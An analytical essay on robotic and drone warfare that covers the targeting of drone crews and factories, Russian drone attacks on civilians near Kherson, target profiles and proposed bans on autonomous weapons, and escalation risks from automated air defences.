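In a made-up example, a drone crew flies eight missions a day, and its army needs 60 days to train a replacement. Shooting down one of the crew's drones prevents one mission, or none if the crew has a spare, while killing the crew prevents 480. The comparison depends on whether crews or drones are scarcer. An army with trained crews waiting for drones would rather lose a crew's missions than its last drones.

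Partial autonomy would make each operator a more valuable target. If software let the same crew run ten drones at once, killing that crew would prevent 4,800 missions. This reason to target operators would disappear only when the machines no longer needed them, and mechanics would still have to repair and arm the machines that returned.

Both armies in Ukraine hunt drone crews. The best-known unit doing this is Rubicon, a large Russian unit that forms the core of Russia's new drone branch. Zoria (2026), in *Russia’s Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots*, describes how Ukraine targeted Rubicon during Operation Vivaldi, the autumn counteroffensive near Lyman. The Ukrainian commander, Andrii Biletskyi, said his corps used drones without limit against every Rubicon position it found, and that the unit's morale fell sharply. Biletskyi was describing his own success, and morale is hard to judge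 from across the front. But fewer working Russian crews would help explain why Ukrainian armour reached the Russian fortifications without being attacked by drones.

The strikes continued on 9 November, when Ukraine said it had hit four Russian drone control posts in a day, including one of Rubicon's (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*). Hyatt (2026), in *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory*, reported the same day on a strike against a Rubicon base in Berdyansk, which may have been the same site. A strike on a Rubicon site in Russia's Kursk region followed eleven days later, according to Rannou (2026), in *Ukrainian forces strike Russian elite 'Rubicon' drone unit deployment site*. These reports are good evidence that Ukraine considers drone crews worth a lot of effort, but they don't reliably show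 how many pilots it kills, because they rely on Ukrainian announcements and Ukraine was still assessing Russian losses from the four control posts.

Berdyansk is 107 kilometres behind the front, more than four times the depth of the kill zone. That zone now extends up to 25 kilometres from the line of contact, according to Dowling in *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization*. Pilots of short-range drones usually have to work inside it, and they are not safe when they return to base either. A strike on the base also endangers the mechanics. Dowling describes Russia's attempt to build more elite drone units under a central command. This may spread good tactics faster, but it also gathers scarce experts in places the enemy can find.

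### Control posts and relays

A control post is worth attacking because several crews may share its screens, aerials and power supply. The United States had a similar reason to bomb an Iranian ground control station in May 2026, after Iran shot down an American drone.

Relays, which pass signals between an operator and a distant machine, are unusual among these targets because an attacker can often disable them without killing anyone. The relay may be a mast on a roof or another drone, and jamming a satellite link hurts nobody directly. If designers respond by making robots less dependent on their links, attacking the links would achieve less, and commanders would have more reason to attack the people who prepare the robots and the plants that build them.

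Armies and civilians also share many communications networks. Russian drones in the Kherson region have hit internet antennas, cutting residents off from news and from each other.

### Factories and electricity

Kallenborn argues that destroying a robot factory or disrupting its suppliers would do far more harm than destroying a few robots in the field. The same was true in the model of two robot armies when they could easily find each other's machines.

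The laws of war allow an army to attack an arms factory but not to aim at the civilians who work there. Those workers are often inside when the factory is hit. On 1 July 2025 Ukrainian drones struck the Kupol plant, which makes air-defence systems and attack drones in Izhevsk, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The regional governor reported three dead and 45 injured. An attack like this makes military sense whether soldiers or robots hold the front, but it becomes more attractive as the enemy depends more on replacing machines.

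Kallenborn mentions a less violent way to attack production. Tampering with the software that robots use to see or steer could cause problems in every machine that runs it, without killing anyone in the factory. An army might not be able to rely on this, because the defender may find the fault and update the software.

Gartzke sees one possible benefit in the growing importance of factories. Armies have sometimes driven out or murdered a conquered population partly because its young men could fight again. If a country's military strength came from its factories, the winner would have less reason to do this. He also imagines factories staffed by robots, which an enemy could destroy without killing anyone, but even then he expects the winner to target people eventually.

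Small, scattered workshops are poor targets, but they all need electricity. An attacker may therefore turn to the power grid, which also heats homes and powers hospitals.

Russia has attacked Ukraine's energy system since autumn 2022, in waves that now include hundreds of drones and missiles. In the winter of 2025–26, temperatures fell to minus 21°C, and millions of people went without heating, power or water for long periods. A UN commission of inquiry examined the effects on civilians, using accounts from 255 people who lived through that winter, as well as from doctors, officials and aid groups. According to *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (United Nations in Ukraine, 2026), the commission concluded in October that Russia was following a state policy of depriving civilians of essential services and making them suffer.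 The commission could not investigate the effects of Ukrainian strikes on Russian energy sites because Russia gave it no access.

Power cuts slow arms factories, so the raids could also serve a military purpose. But the Ukrainian news site h.ua reports that the commission cites an August statement in which the Russian defence ministry promised more strikes and warned Ukrainians that they would freeze in winter. That warning was not needed to stop drone production, which suggests that the raids had another aim too.

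### Hunting civilians around Kherson

Ukraine retook Kherson, on the right bank of the Dnipro river, in November 2022, and Russian forces withdrew to the opposite bank. From July 2024, Russian drone pilots there systematically attacked civilians across the river, according to the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *They are hunting us* (2025). The commission interviewed 91 people and examined more than 300 videos, 124 of which it matched to their exact locations.

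The pilots mostly used commercial drones adapted to drop explosives. They attacked people who were walking, cycling, waiting for buses or standing in their yards. In some attacks on cars, they waited for the passengers to open the doors. Drones also hit ambulances, and some of the wounded bled to death before help arrived. The commission ruled out mistaken identity because most attacks took place in daylight and the drones' cameras showed the victims clearly.

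According to Ukrainian prosecutors, these attacks had killed 146 civilians and injured 1,405 in two districts of the Kherson region by 10 March 2025. The commission found attacks in the city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of the river. It concluded that Russian forces had committed war crimes and the crime against humanity of murder, and that the main purpose of the attacks was to spread terror.

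In October 2025 the UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* extended the findings to more than 300 kilometres of waterfront in three regions. Local authorities there had counted over 200 civilians killed and 2,000 injured since July 2024. Drones had also set houses on fire, and other drones had then hovered above to keep neighbours and firefighters away. Thousands of people had left, and the commission now concluded that Russia was carrying out a coordinated policy to drive people out. Human Rights Watch also found that the attacks had caused residents to flee, and that most of those who stayed were older or could not easily leave.

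Russia says Ukrainian drones attack civilians on its side of the river. The commission could not confirm this because Russia refused to cooperate, so the evidence about the two armies is very uneven.

### Did the lack of soldiers cause these attacks?

Kherson looks like the future that Gartzke warned about, but his theory does not explain it well. In his theory, commanders turn to civilians because they can't find enough soldiers to hurt. Ukraine still had soldiers along the river, and nothing in the commission's account suggests that the pilots had run out of military targets. Russia wanted the residents gone, and it claims the whole region as its territory, including the part it does not hold.

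Drones probably contributed in a different way, by making such attacks cheap and safer for the attacker. Few commanders would fire a cruise missile at one cyclist or send a crewed helicopter across a river to chase him. A pilot with a small commercial drone can attack him from a safe building and often reuse the drone. This effect depends on the attacker's machines rather than on how many soldiers the defender has at the front, so an army could hunt civilians this way even if its opponent had no robots.

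The timing also fits the theory poorly. Russia began its campaign against Ukraine's power grid in 2022, long before robots did much of the work at the front. The campaign continued while Russian infantry suffered enormous losses and Russia still had Ukrainian infantry to attack, so replacing soldiers with machines cannot have been necessary for the attacks on the grid.

Ground-robot missions and civilian casualties both rose in Ukraine in 2026, though the two may not be connected. Monthly missions roughly quadrupled between January and October. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that attacks killed 372 civilians and injured 1,981 that October, 95 per cent more casualties than a year earlier. Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026) reports that more civilians died in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

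The weapons used suggest other causes. The table uses the UN figures in h.ua's *У жовтні 2026 року російські атаки забрали життя щонайменше 372 цивільних* (2026), and the last two columns and the "everything else" row are calculated from them.

| Weapon, October 2026 | Killed | Injured | Total | Share of casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 1,285 | 55% |
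| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 448 | 19% |
| Guided bombs | 92 | 331 | 423 | 18% |
| Everything else | 35 | 162 | 197 | 8% |

Crewed aircraft drop the guided bombs, which killed twice as many people in October as in September. Russia was also producing far more long-range drones than the year before. More weapons in the air would have killed more civilians even if Ukraine had kept its infantry where it was. A better test would be whether attacks on civilians rose sooner near parts of the front where robots replaced soldiers early than near similar parts where they did so late.

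Bombers destroyed cities in the Second World War, decades before anyone could build a robotic army, so the mass killing of civilians does not require robots. But Gartzke points out that Britain and the United States invested in heavy bombers partly to spare their infantry another slaughter in the trenches, and those bombers killed civilians in very large numbers. This supports a weaker version of his claim, in which governments that want to protect their soldiers choose weapons that move the killing elsewhere. The comparison is limited, however, because bomber crews were still in great danger and the Allies still had plenty of German soldiers to fight at the front.

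### American drones and Pakistani cities

The closest statistical test of the prediction comes from a war in which only one side had drones. In *The drawbacks of drones*, Gartzke and Walsh (2022) studied the American drone campaign against militants in Pakistan, the longest of its kind. They compared drone strikes with the terrorist attacks that followed, separating the effect of killing militants from that of killing civilians. They also distinguished terrorist attacks on civilians in cities from those on government targets.

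Drone strikes that killed militants led to more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on the government. Civilian deaths from the strikes had no discernible effect on terrorism. This goes against the common explanation that drones cause terrorism by killing bystanders, which angers people into joining the militants.

Gartzke and Walsh think the drone strikes pushed militants out of the tribal areas and into the cities. The militants did not know the ground there, and the police and army were stronger, so they chose civilians as easier targets. Walsh (2018) also sees a political purpose in the choice in *Is Technology the Answer?*, a chapter that draws on an earlier version of the study. Most of the groups could not reach the United States, but they could hurt Pakistan, whose government was helping the Americans find targets. If the attacks made that government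 stop helping, the drones would become less effective.

Drone strikes do not happen at random, so their effects are hard to measure. The United States may strike more when militants are already preparing attacks, and the strikes would then seem to cause violence that was coming anyway. In *Gone with the wind*, Mahmood and Jetter (2023) try to solve this problem using daily wind conditions. Wind affects whether a drone can strike, but it should not otherwise affect how many attacks terrorists carry out later. Using 420 strikes from 2006 to 2016, they estimate that drones caused up to 19 per cent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan in that period, and more than 3,000 deaths. The method would fail if the weather also changed the militants' plans.

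Other research finds that drones reduced violence. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* links the American programme to 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month in the area it covered, where there had been about 21 a month before. *The Impact of U.S. Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, which covers 2007 to 2011, also finds that terrorist attacks became rarer and less deadly.

Geography may explain part of the disagreement. If militants left the areas under the drones, violence would fall there and rise in the cities. Suppose strikes prevented ten attacks a month that would have killed two people each in the tribal areas, but led to four a month that killed ten each in the cities. There would be six fewer attacks and 20 more deaths a month. A researcher who looked only at the tribal areas would count the programme as a success.

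The Pakistani case supports Gartzke's expectation that the weaker side will attack its enemy's allies and civilians when it cannot reach the enemy's pilots. But militants might also have fled to the cities to escape crewed aircraft. American soldiers were also within reach across the border in Afghanistan, and some of the groups attacked them. These movements had already used terrorism before the drones came, while a state with missiles and an army has other ways to respond.

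### Why attack civilians if it seldom works?

Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) compares two ways of using air power to make an enemy give in. Punishment means hurting civilians until their government yields, while denial means destroying what the enemy needs to fight. Pape finds that denial works better and that punishment seldom works. Ukraine's government has not given in after four winters of attacks on its power grid.

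Walsh explains in his summary of Pape that denial works best against armies that need large flows of supplies and worst against guerrillas, who need few. A robotic force needs a steady supply of batteries, spare parts and new machines, so Pape's finding implies that a commander facing one should bomb depots and factories rather than apartment blocks. Pape did not study robotic armies, though, and small drones that fit in a van may be harder to cut off than tanks were.

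A government may still try to punish the enemy's civilians because its own robots have been beaten and it cannot cut off the enemy's supplies. Gartzke notes that a ban on attacking civilians favours the side with better technology, since the weaker side must then fight robots it cannot beat. The weaker side's leaders may know that attacking civilians is unlikely to work but think surrender is worse.

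Bad odds can also look acceptable when the raids are cheap. By the same calculation as in the imagined war over an island, a government that values victory at $20 billion and spends $100 million a month on bombing cities needs only a 0.5 per cent chance of success each month to justify the expense. At those odds, ten months of bombing would fail 95 times in 100. The calculation leaves out the people being bombed because the government ordering the raids does not count them, though it may count retaliatory damage to its own cities.

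Pape's finding is about making a government change its mind, but some attacks on civilians have another aim. Around Kherson, Russian drones could empty the riverbank without the Ukrainian government deciding anything, because individual households decided to leave.

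## What separates a weapon that attacks equipment from one that attacks people?

The Russian pilots who hunted civilians around Kherson could see whom they were attacking. An autonomous weapon has no pilot choosing its targets, so its designers must describe them in advance, in terms that a sensor can measure. This description is called a target profile. A rule that let autonomous weapons attack equipment but not people would mainly restrict what a target profile may contain.

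### From sensor to attack

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from a British group that campaigns on weapons, describes an autonomous weapon's attack in three steps. A sensor takes a reading, the weapon compares it with a target profile, and the weapon attacks if they match. A commander using a gun or an ordinary bomb decides where and when to apply force, while a commander using an autonomous weapon decides what kind of thing to attack and leaves the exact place and time to the weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) repeats the Red Cross's point that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, rather than the user.

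A landmine is the simplest example. Its sensor may be a pressure plate on a spring, and its target profile is a minimum weight. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under anything heavier than about 150. The anti-personnel mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat can set it off too. Every target profile is a similar approximation, which misses some intended targets if it is narrow and includes other things if it is loose.

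*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. It also counts some loitering munitions and the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles as autonomous weapons. Armies typically use autonomous weapons other than mines only against things like missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and nearly always with a person watching who can intervene.

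### A radar, a vehicle and a human figure

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, flies over an area searching for radar signals. When it detects one like those stored in its memory, it dives at the source and explodes. Other weapons could use an ordinary or heat-sensing camera and software trained on thousands of pictures to detect the shape of a vehicle or a person.

| Target profile | What else might match | How the target's legal status can change before the strike |
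|---|---|---|
| Radar emission | Other radars with similar signals | Seldom, because a military radar remains a lawful target |
| Shape of a vehicle | Civilian vehicles of a similar shape | Seldom for a tank, but a borrowed truck is a lawful target only while the army uses it |
| Human figure | Every civilian in the area | Within seconds, if a soldier is wounded or surrenders |

Turning a radar-seeking weapon into one that recognises vehicles takes a camera and new software. Going from vehicles to people takes much less. A small drone with a camera, a processor and an explosive charge could attack trucks one day and people the next if its owner loaded a different recognition model. The charge might also need changing, since one that can pierce a tank is not the best choice against scattered infantry, but many charges work against both soldiers and light vehicles.

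Diplomats have already faced this problem with mines. Anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines differ mainly in the weight that sets them off and the amount of explosive inside, so negotiators worried that a person might set off an anti-vehicle mine with a sensitive fuse. They could argue about the fuse because it is a physical part, but in a robotic weapon the difference between a vehicle profile and a human one may exist only in software.

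### Why people are the harder case

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly hurt to defend themselves. A sensor cannot measure any of these conditions directly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. If he plans to sell them for his own gain, he remains protected, but if he is taking them to the enemy, he is a lawful target while he does it, and camera footage of the theft would look the same in both cases.

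Soldiers surrender in many ways, and governments do not agree on what a white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, the United States and Canada as a request to talk. A soldier putting down his rifle may also look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. The two Russians who held up a cardboard sign in front of Ukrainian robots in 2025 presumably survived because an operator read it.

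Designers could try to narrow the profile. Article 36 describes a range from the heat shape of any human body to the biometric data of particular people. An army would want a profile of an "enemy fighter", which falls between the two, but fighters can change clothes and civilians may carry rifles. Officials may also settle for a crude substitute for that profile. Article 36 notes that officials reportedly assumed men of military age were combatants when counting casualties from American drone strikes, and asks why a weapon might not one day use the same assumption to choose its targets.

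An artillery shell cannot recognise a surrender either, and it is lawful to fire one at a trench. But the gunner's commander has judged one place at one moment, and the shell lands within a minute or so. An autonomous weapon may attack hours after its user activated it, and the user will not know whom it will attack. The ICRC argues that when users activate such a weapon, they must therefore be able to foresee that every strike it might make will be lawful. This is not much harder for a weapon that searches one trench for 30 seconds than for a shell, but it is close to impossible for one that searches a district all afternoon if the targets are people.

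### The same detector in four places

Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of true targets and 2 per cent of everything else, and that the weapon attacks whatever it flags. If there are T true targets and N other objects or people in the area, the share of attacks that hit the wrong thing is:

0.02N/(0.95T + 0.02N)

| What is in the area | True targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of attacks that are wrong |
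|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tanks and 40 civilian vehicles | 9.5 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 10 fighters and 490 civilians | 9.5 | 9.8 | 51% |
| 10 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles | 9.5 | 40 | 81% |
| 10 fighters and 5 civilians | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1% |

The detector is equally good in all four cases. It flags about 10 tanks and 1 civilian vehicle in the first case, but about 10 fighters and 10 civilians in the second, because there are so many more civilians to misidentify. To reduce the civilian share of those flagged in the second case to 8 per cent, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.16 per cent, or about one civilian in 600.

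The third and fourth cases complicate the argument for separating equipment from people. An anti-tank weapon in a busy city would mostly destroy civilian vehicles, while an anti-personnel weapon in an almost empty stretch of front, like much of Ukraine's kill zone, would rarely hit a civilian. An army could reasonably say that where a weapon operates matters more than what it targets. The ICRC partly agrees, since it also wants to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians.

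But emptying the area of civilians does not protect fighters who are wounded or surrendering. If three of the ten fighters are badly hurt or trying to surrender, and the detector cannot distinguish them from the rest, about 30 per cent of its attacks will hit people the law protects, even with no civilians present. With 490 civilians in the area, the share rises to about two-thirds. Anti-tank weapons have this problem less often because a tank can't surrender independently of its crew, but they can still strike a crew that is trying to surrender.

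The calculation also treats each mistake as independent, which is optimistic. If the software mistakes one model of delivery van for a troop carrier, it will probably do so every time it sees that model. Software trained on pictures can make mistakes that no person would expect, because it may rely on similarities that a person wouldn't notice. A commander may therefore be unable to predict what the weapon will attack. The enemy will also try to fool the software, so the false-alarm rate on a test range is a poor guide to the rate in battle.

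### How an equipment-only rule could wear away

The ban in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* covers force against persons "directly as opposed to against objects", so a weapon could still home in on a tank and kill its crew. The rule would protect an infantryman on foot but not in an armoured carrier. This may be a sensible place for the line, since armies will not give up anti-tank weapons, but they could also stretch the meaning of "equipment". Soldiers in Ukraine often travel by pickup or motorcycle, and a weapon set to target motorcycles would very nearly be targeting the people who ride them.

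The ICRC tries to prevent this with a second limit, because a ban on human profiles alone would be easy to get around. Autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Ordinary trucks would be off limits even when soldiers were using them, because fleeing civilians drive similar ones. A radar-seeking weapon could also hit people if its makers set it to look for a drone controller's radio signal, since the controller is military equipment that a pilot might be holding.

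Jamming also weakens the rule. Suppose a pilot marks a soldier, jamming cuts the link, and software follows the soldier until the drone hits him. The ICRC's ban would not apply, because a person chose the target and the drone only locked on. But if the soldier runs behind a wall and two people come out the other side, the software has to give up or pick one. An army that loses many drones this way will want them to pick, and the engineers can describe the change as an improvement in tracking. Even without that change, a drone that has lost its pilot probably can't turn away at the last moment from a soldier who raises his hands, as a pilot could.

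Soldiers who work beside robots raise a different problem. If an autonomous weapon attacks a supply robot and kills three soldiers unloading it, the weapon's owner can say that the robot was the target. The rule of proportionality forbids excessive incidental harm to civilians but does not count harm to enemy soldiers. The owner could program the weapon to hold its fire when people are close to the robot, but soldiers would soon learn to stand next to their robots. Article 36 similarly warns that if weapons hold fire when they detect an ambulance or a red cross, armies might start to misuse the emblem. It also objects that such weapons would leave civilians to prove that they are civilians, although the law requires attackers to presume it.

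Finally, one side may drop the rule. If only one army's weapons may attack infantry, the other needs pilots to do the same, and it may not have enough. It could respond with a software update, without building new weapons. Each government would know this about the other and might keep a target profile for people ready. Mines are a discouraging precedent. States agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, but in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the treaty because they feared Russia, before any war had reached their territory.

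### What is known about autonomous attacks on people

If mines count as autonomous weapons, such weapons have been killing people for generations. It is much less certain whether one that moves and searches for its victims has ever killed anyone.

The best-known case comes from Libya, where in spring 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself using machine vision. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons in Libya were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

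This is weaker than many headlines suggested. The "or" leaves open which kind of weapon carried out any particular attack. A weapon that can attack without a link may still have had one that day, and the panel did not describe a specific strike in which a Kargu-2 chose a person. The convoys also contained vehicles, which may have been the targets. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that the weapons had killed anyone. GPB reported that Zachary Kallenborn, who had written the year before about killing the humans behind robots, said this was probably the first known case of its kind, but only if someone had died.

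The phrase "suffered significant casualties" seems to have caused some of the confusion. An article from The Verge, which the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook, used it to describe the effect of the drones and autonomous weapons on Haftar's forces. In the panel's own text, the phrase immediately follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and appears to describe losses among those systems. The article also noted that the panel never explicitly said the weapons had killed people.

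Turkey denied the account through Ismail Demir, then head of its defence procurement agency, who said that Turkish forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. An autonomous attack on people in Libya is plausible but unproven, and neither his denial nor the manufacturer's advertising settles the matter. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* notes that people on the ground could hardly have told whether a drone had an operator, because it would look the same either way.

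The evidence from Ukraine in 2025 and 2026 has a similar gap. Noone's report of fully autonomous drones does not identify an attack in which a weapon picked out a person by itself. Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1 per cent of systems in combat are truly autonomous, but its estimate does not identify such an attack either. The two armies use so many drones that even 1 per cent could mean a lot of attacks, but they could all have been on vehicles.

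Machines in that war have probably come closest to attacking people on their own when a pilot marked a soldier and software guided the drone over the last stretch. Video of the hit would not show whether a pilot or the software chose the target.

### The proposed ban

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly, and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand and predict. The treaty would limit what other autonomous weapons can target, how long and over what area they can operate, and their use near civilians. A person would have to supervise them and be able to step in. The ICRC argues that a ban works best before armies rely on a weapon, and cites the ban on blinding lasers as an example.

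A ban on targeting people would not be enough. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supports one but warns that it would not address many other dangers of autonomous weapons. The anti-tank weapon in a busy city is one example.

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC called on governments to finish negotiating a treaty restricting autonomous weapons by 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Governments missed that deadline without having begun formal negotiations. Their talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

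Most governments say they want to move faster. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to advance to negotiations, according to Løvold's (2026) *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. The resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", so a vote for it was not necessarily a vote to ban weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower count of states that support binding rules, but according to Jurist, that count includes states that were only open to negotiating them.

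The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Existing law does forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so a commander who released the detector among 490 civilians would very probably be breaking it. A blanket ban would also rule out using an accurate anti-personnel weapon on a battlefield with no civilians, where the alternative might be a heavier artillery barrage.

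Existing law is hard to rely on because states disagree about how it applies. An attack must be aimed at a "specific military objective", and SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports a dispute over how specific that has to be. Some think a class of targets is enough, which would allow a commander to release a weapon against any enemy tank in a valley. Others think the target must be more specific, which could make many such attacks unlawful. A government that says the present law is sufficient still has to say which interpretation it accepts.

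The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Early in the week, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates then cut back the text behind closed doors. By about two o'clock on the last night, the draft no longer included a commitment to a treaty, but it still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but Jurist's account of the outcome agrees with his.

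A group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only then will states decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss have a point, because the experts now have a task and a deadline. But the United States or Russia can still refuse to make the instrument binding in 2028, and the agreed wording does not commit anyone to a ban on targeting people.

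Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines. They would not need the consent of the United States or Russia, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.

### Could anyone check?

An inspector can dig up a mine and measure how much weight sets it off, but can learn far less from examining a camera drone. The drone's owner can replace its target profile in minutes. The inspector would also have to find out whether the drone chooses its own targets, since the same machine may have both remotely operated and autonomous modes.

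One difference is visible in the hardware, because a weapon that carries only a radar receiver cannot recognise a human figure, whatever software its owner installs. A treaty that limited autonomous weapons to such sensors would be much easier to verify than one that allowed cameras but banned human profiles. But it would also outlaw autonomous weapons that recognise tanks by their shape, which armies are unlikely to accept, and it would not stop a government from giving its remotely operated drones a hidden autonomous mode.

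Governments could instead let inspectors examine the software and record a digital fingerprint of each approved version. Anyone who captured a drone could then check whether its software matched. But a drone that has exploded may leave no readable memory, and few armies would let foreigners study software that an enemy could learn to fool. National reviews of new weapons avoid that risk, but each government carries out its own, so they would do little to reassure a rival.

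Records from the weapon would be better evidence. A drone could store the picture that triggered each attack, the profile it matched and whether a person had approved the strike. Investigators with those records could have answered most of the questions about Libya. But the army that owns the weapon would normally hold them, and it could hide or destroy the embarrassing ones.

A ban that nobody can reliably verify in wartime could have some effect before a war. Manufacturers could not openly advertise weapons that hunt people, and armies could not practise with them in public exercises. A government that wanted them would have to develop them in secret or wait until the fighting started, and its first versions would probably make more mistakes.

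## Can robotic forces widen a war that no one chose to widen?

Robotic forces could widen a war by mistaking a neutral country's aircraft for an enemy missile, which may bring that country into the war. Other mistakes, such as taking a delivery van for a troop carrier, usually happen in a country already at war. Opposing robotic forces might also answer each other's attacks faster than their governments can intervene, or damage an enemy's nuclear forces in what the attacker regards as an ordinary raid. Real wars offer evidence about mistaken identity and raids on nuclear forces, but the evidence about exchanges too fast for governments to stop comes only from models and wargames.

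### When a machine misidentifies its target

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the two crew members of a British Tornado and the pilot of an American F/A-18. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance, including these losses. It found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that operators had been trained to trust the software. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, when people would have little time to check each target. But in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

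Of the 11 targets the Patriots engaged, nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five was friendly. The share was this high, even though the Patriots shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, because friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered the missiles.

The software was only part of the problem. A British defence ministry report, which FlightGlobal (2004) summarised, found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly had probably lost power, though it seemed to the aircrew to be working. The Patriot battery was in "autonomous mode", which apparently meant that it had operators but lacked its usual communications. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the Patriot crew believed it was defending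 itself and followed its procedures.

More people were involved in the loss of the F/A-18. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an Iraqi missile. Having several people check a target may add little safety if they all trust the same wrong information. Horowitz and colleagues warn of this "automation bias", in which people defer to a system instead of using their own judgement.

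In another incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery but injured no one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The battery's mistake may have led him to think it was Iraqi.

People make such mistakes without automatic air defences too. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members all survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later reported that a piloted Kuwaiti fighter was suspected. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported preliminary findings that one American aircraft brought down another, an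 F-16, on 4 December. These cases cannot show whether crews or automated defences make more mistakes, because nobody has published comparable error rates.

None of these mistakes widened a war, because the victims were on the same side as the people who shot at them. In a crisis, many of the aircraft nearby might belong to a rival or a neutral country. Suppose 200 of them a day came within range of a similar force for 60 days, and each ran the 2003 risk of one in 20,500. The chance that the force would shoot down at least one is:

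1 − (1 − 1/20,500)¹²⁰⁰⁰ = 44 per cent

The real risk could be much lower, since forces that are not yet fighting usually have stricter rules about when to fire. It could also be higher, because foreign aircraft do not carry the equipment that would identify them as friendly. A shootdown would not necessarily start a war, especially if the aircraft had no crew, since governments have often not retaliated when they lost a drone.

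### When automated forces react to each other

The F-16 pilot reacted once and the exchange ended. Two automated forces might keep reacting to each other. Suppose each side's software answers every attack with one that is 10 per cent stronger. After 24 replies, the latest attack is about ten times as strong as the first (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8). At one reply a day, the two governments have 24 days to talk, look for mediators or order their forces to stop, but at one reply a minute they have only 24 minutes, and the exchange could be over before ministers have agreed on what happened.

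Few weapons could sustain one reply a minute. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 12 minutes to cover 20 kilometres, so 24 successive replies would take almost five hours. Guns, short-range missiles and jammers could respond much faster.

| Replies | Strength compared with the first attack | One reply a minute | One every 12 minutes | One a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 times | 6 minutes | 1.2 hours | 6 days |
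| 12 | 3.1 times | 12 minutes | 2.4 hours | 12 days |
| 24 | 9.8 times | 24 minutes | 4.8 hours | 24 days |

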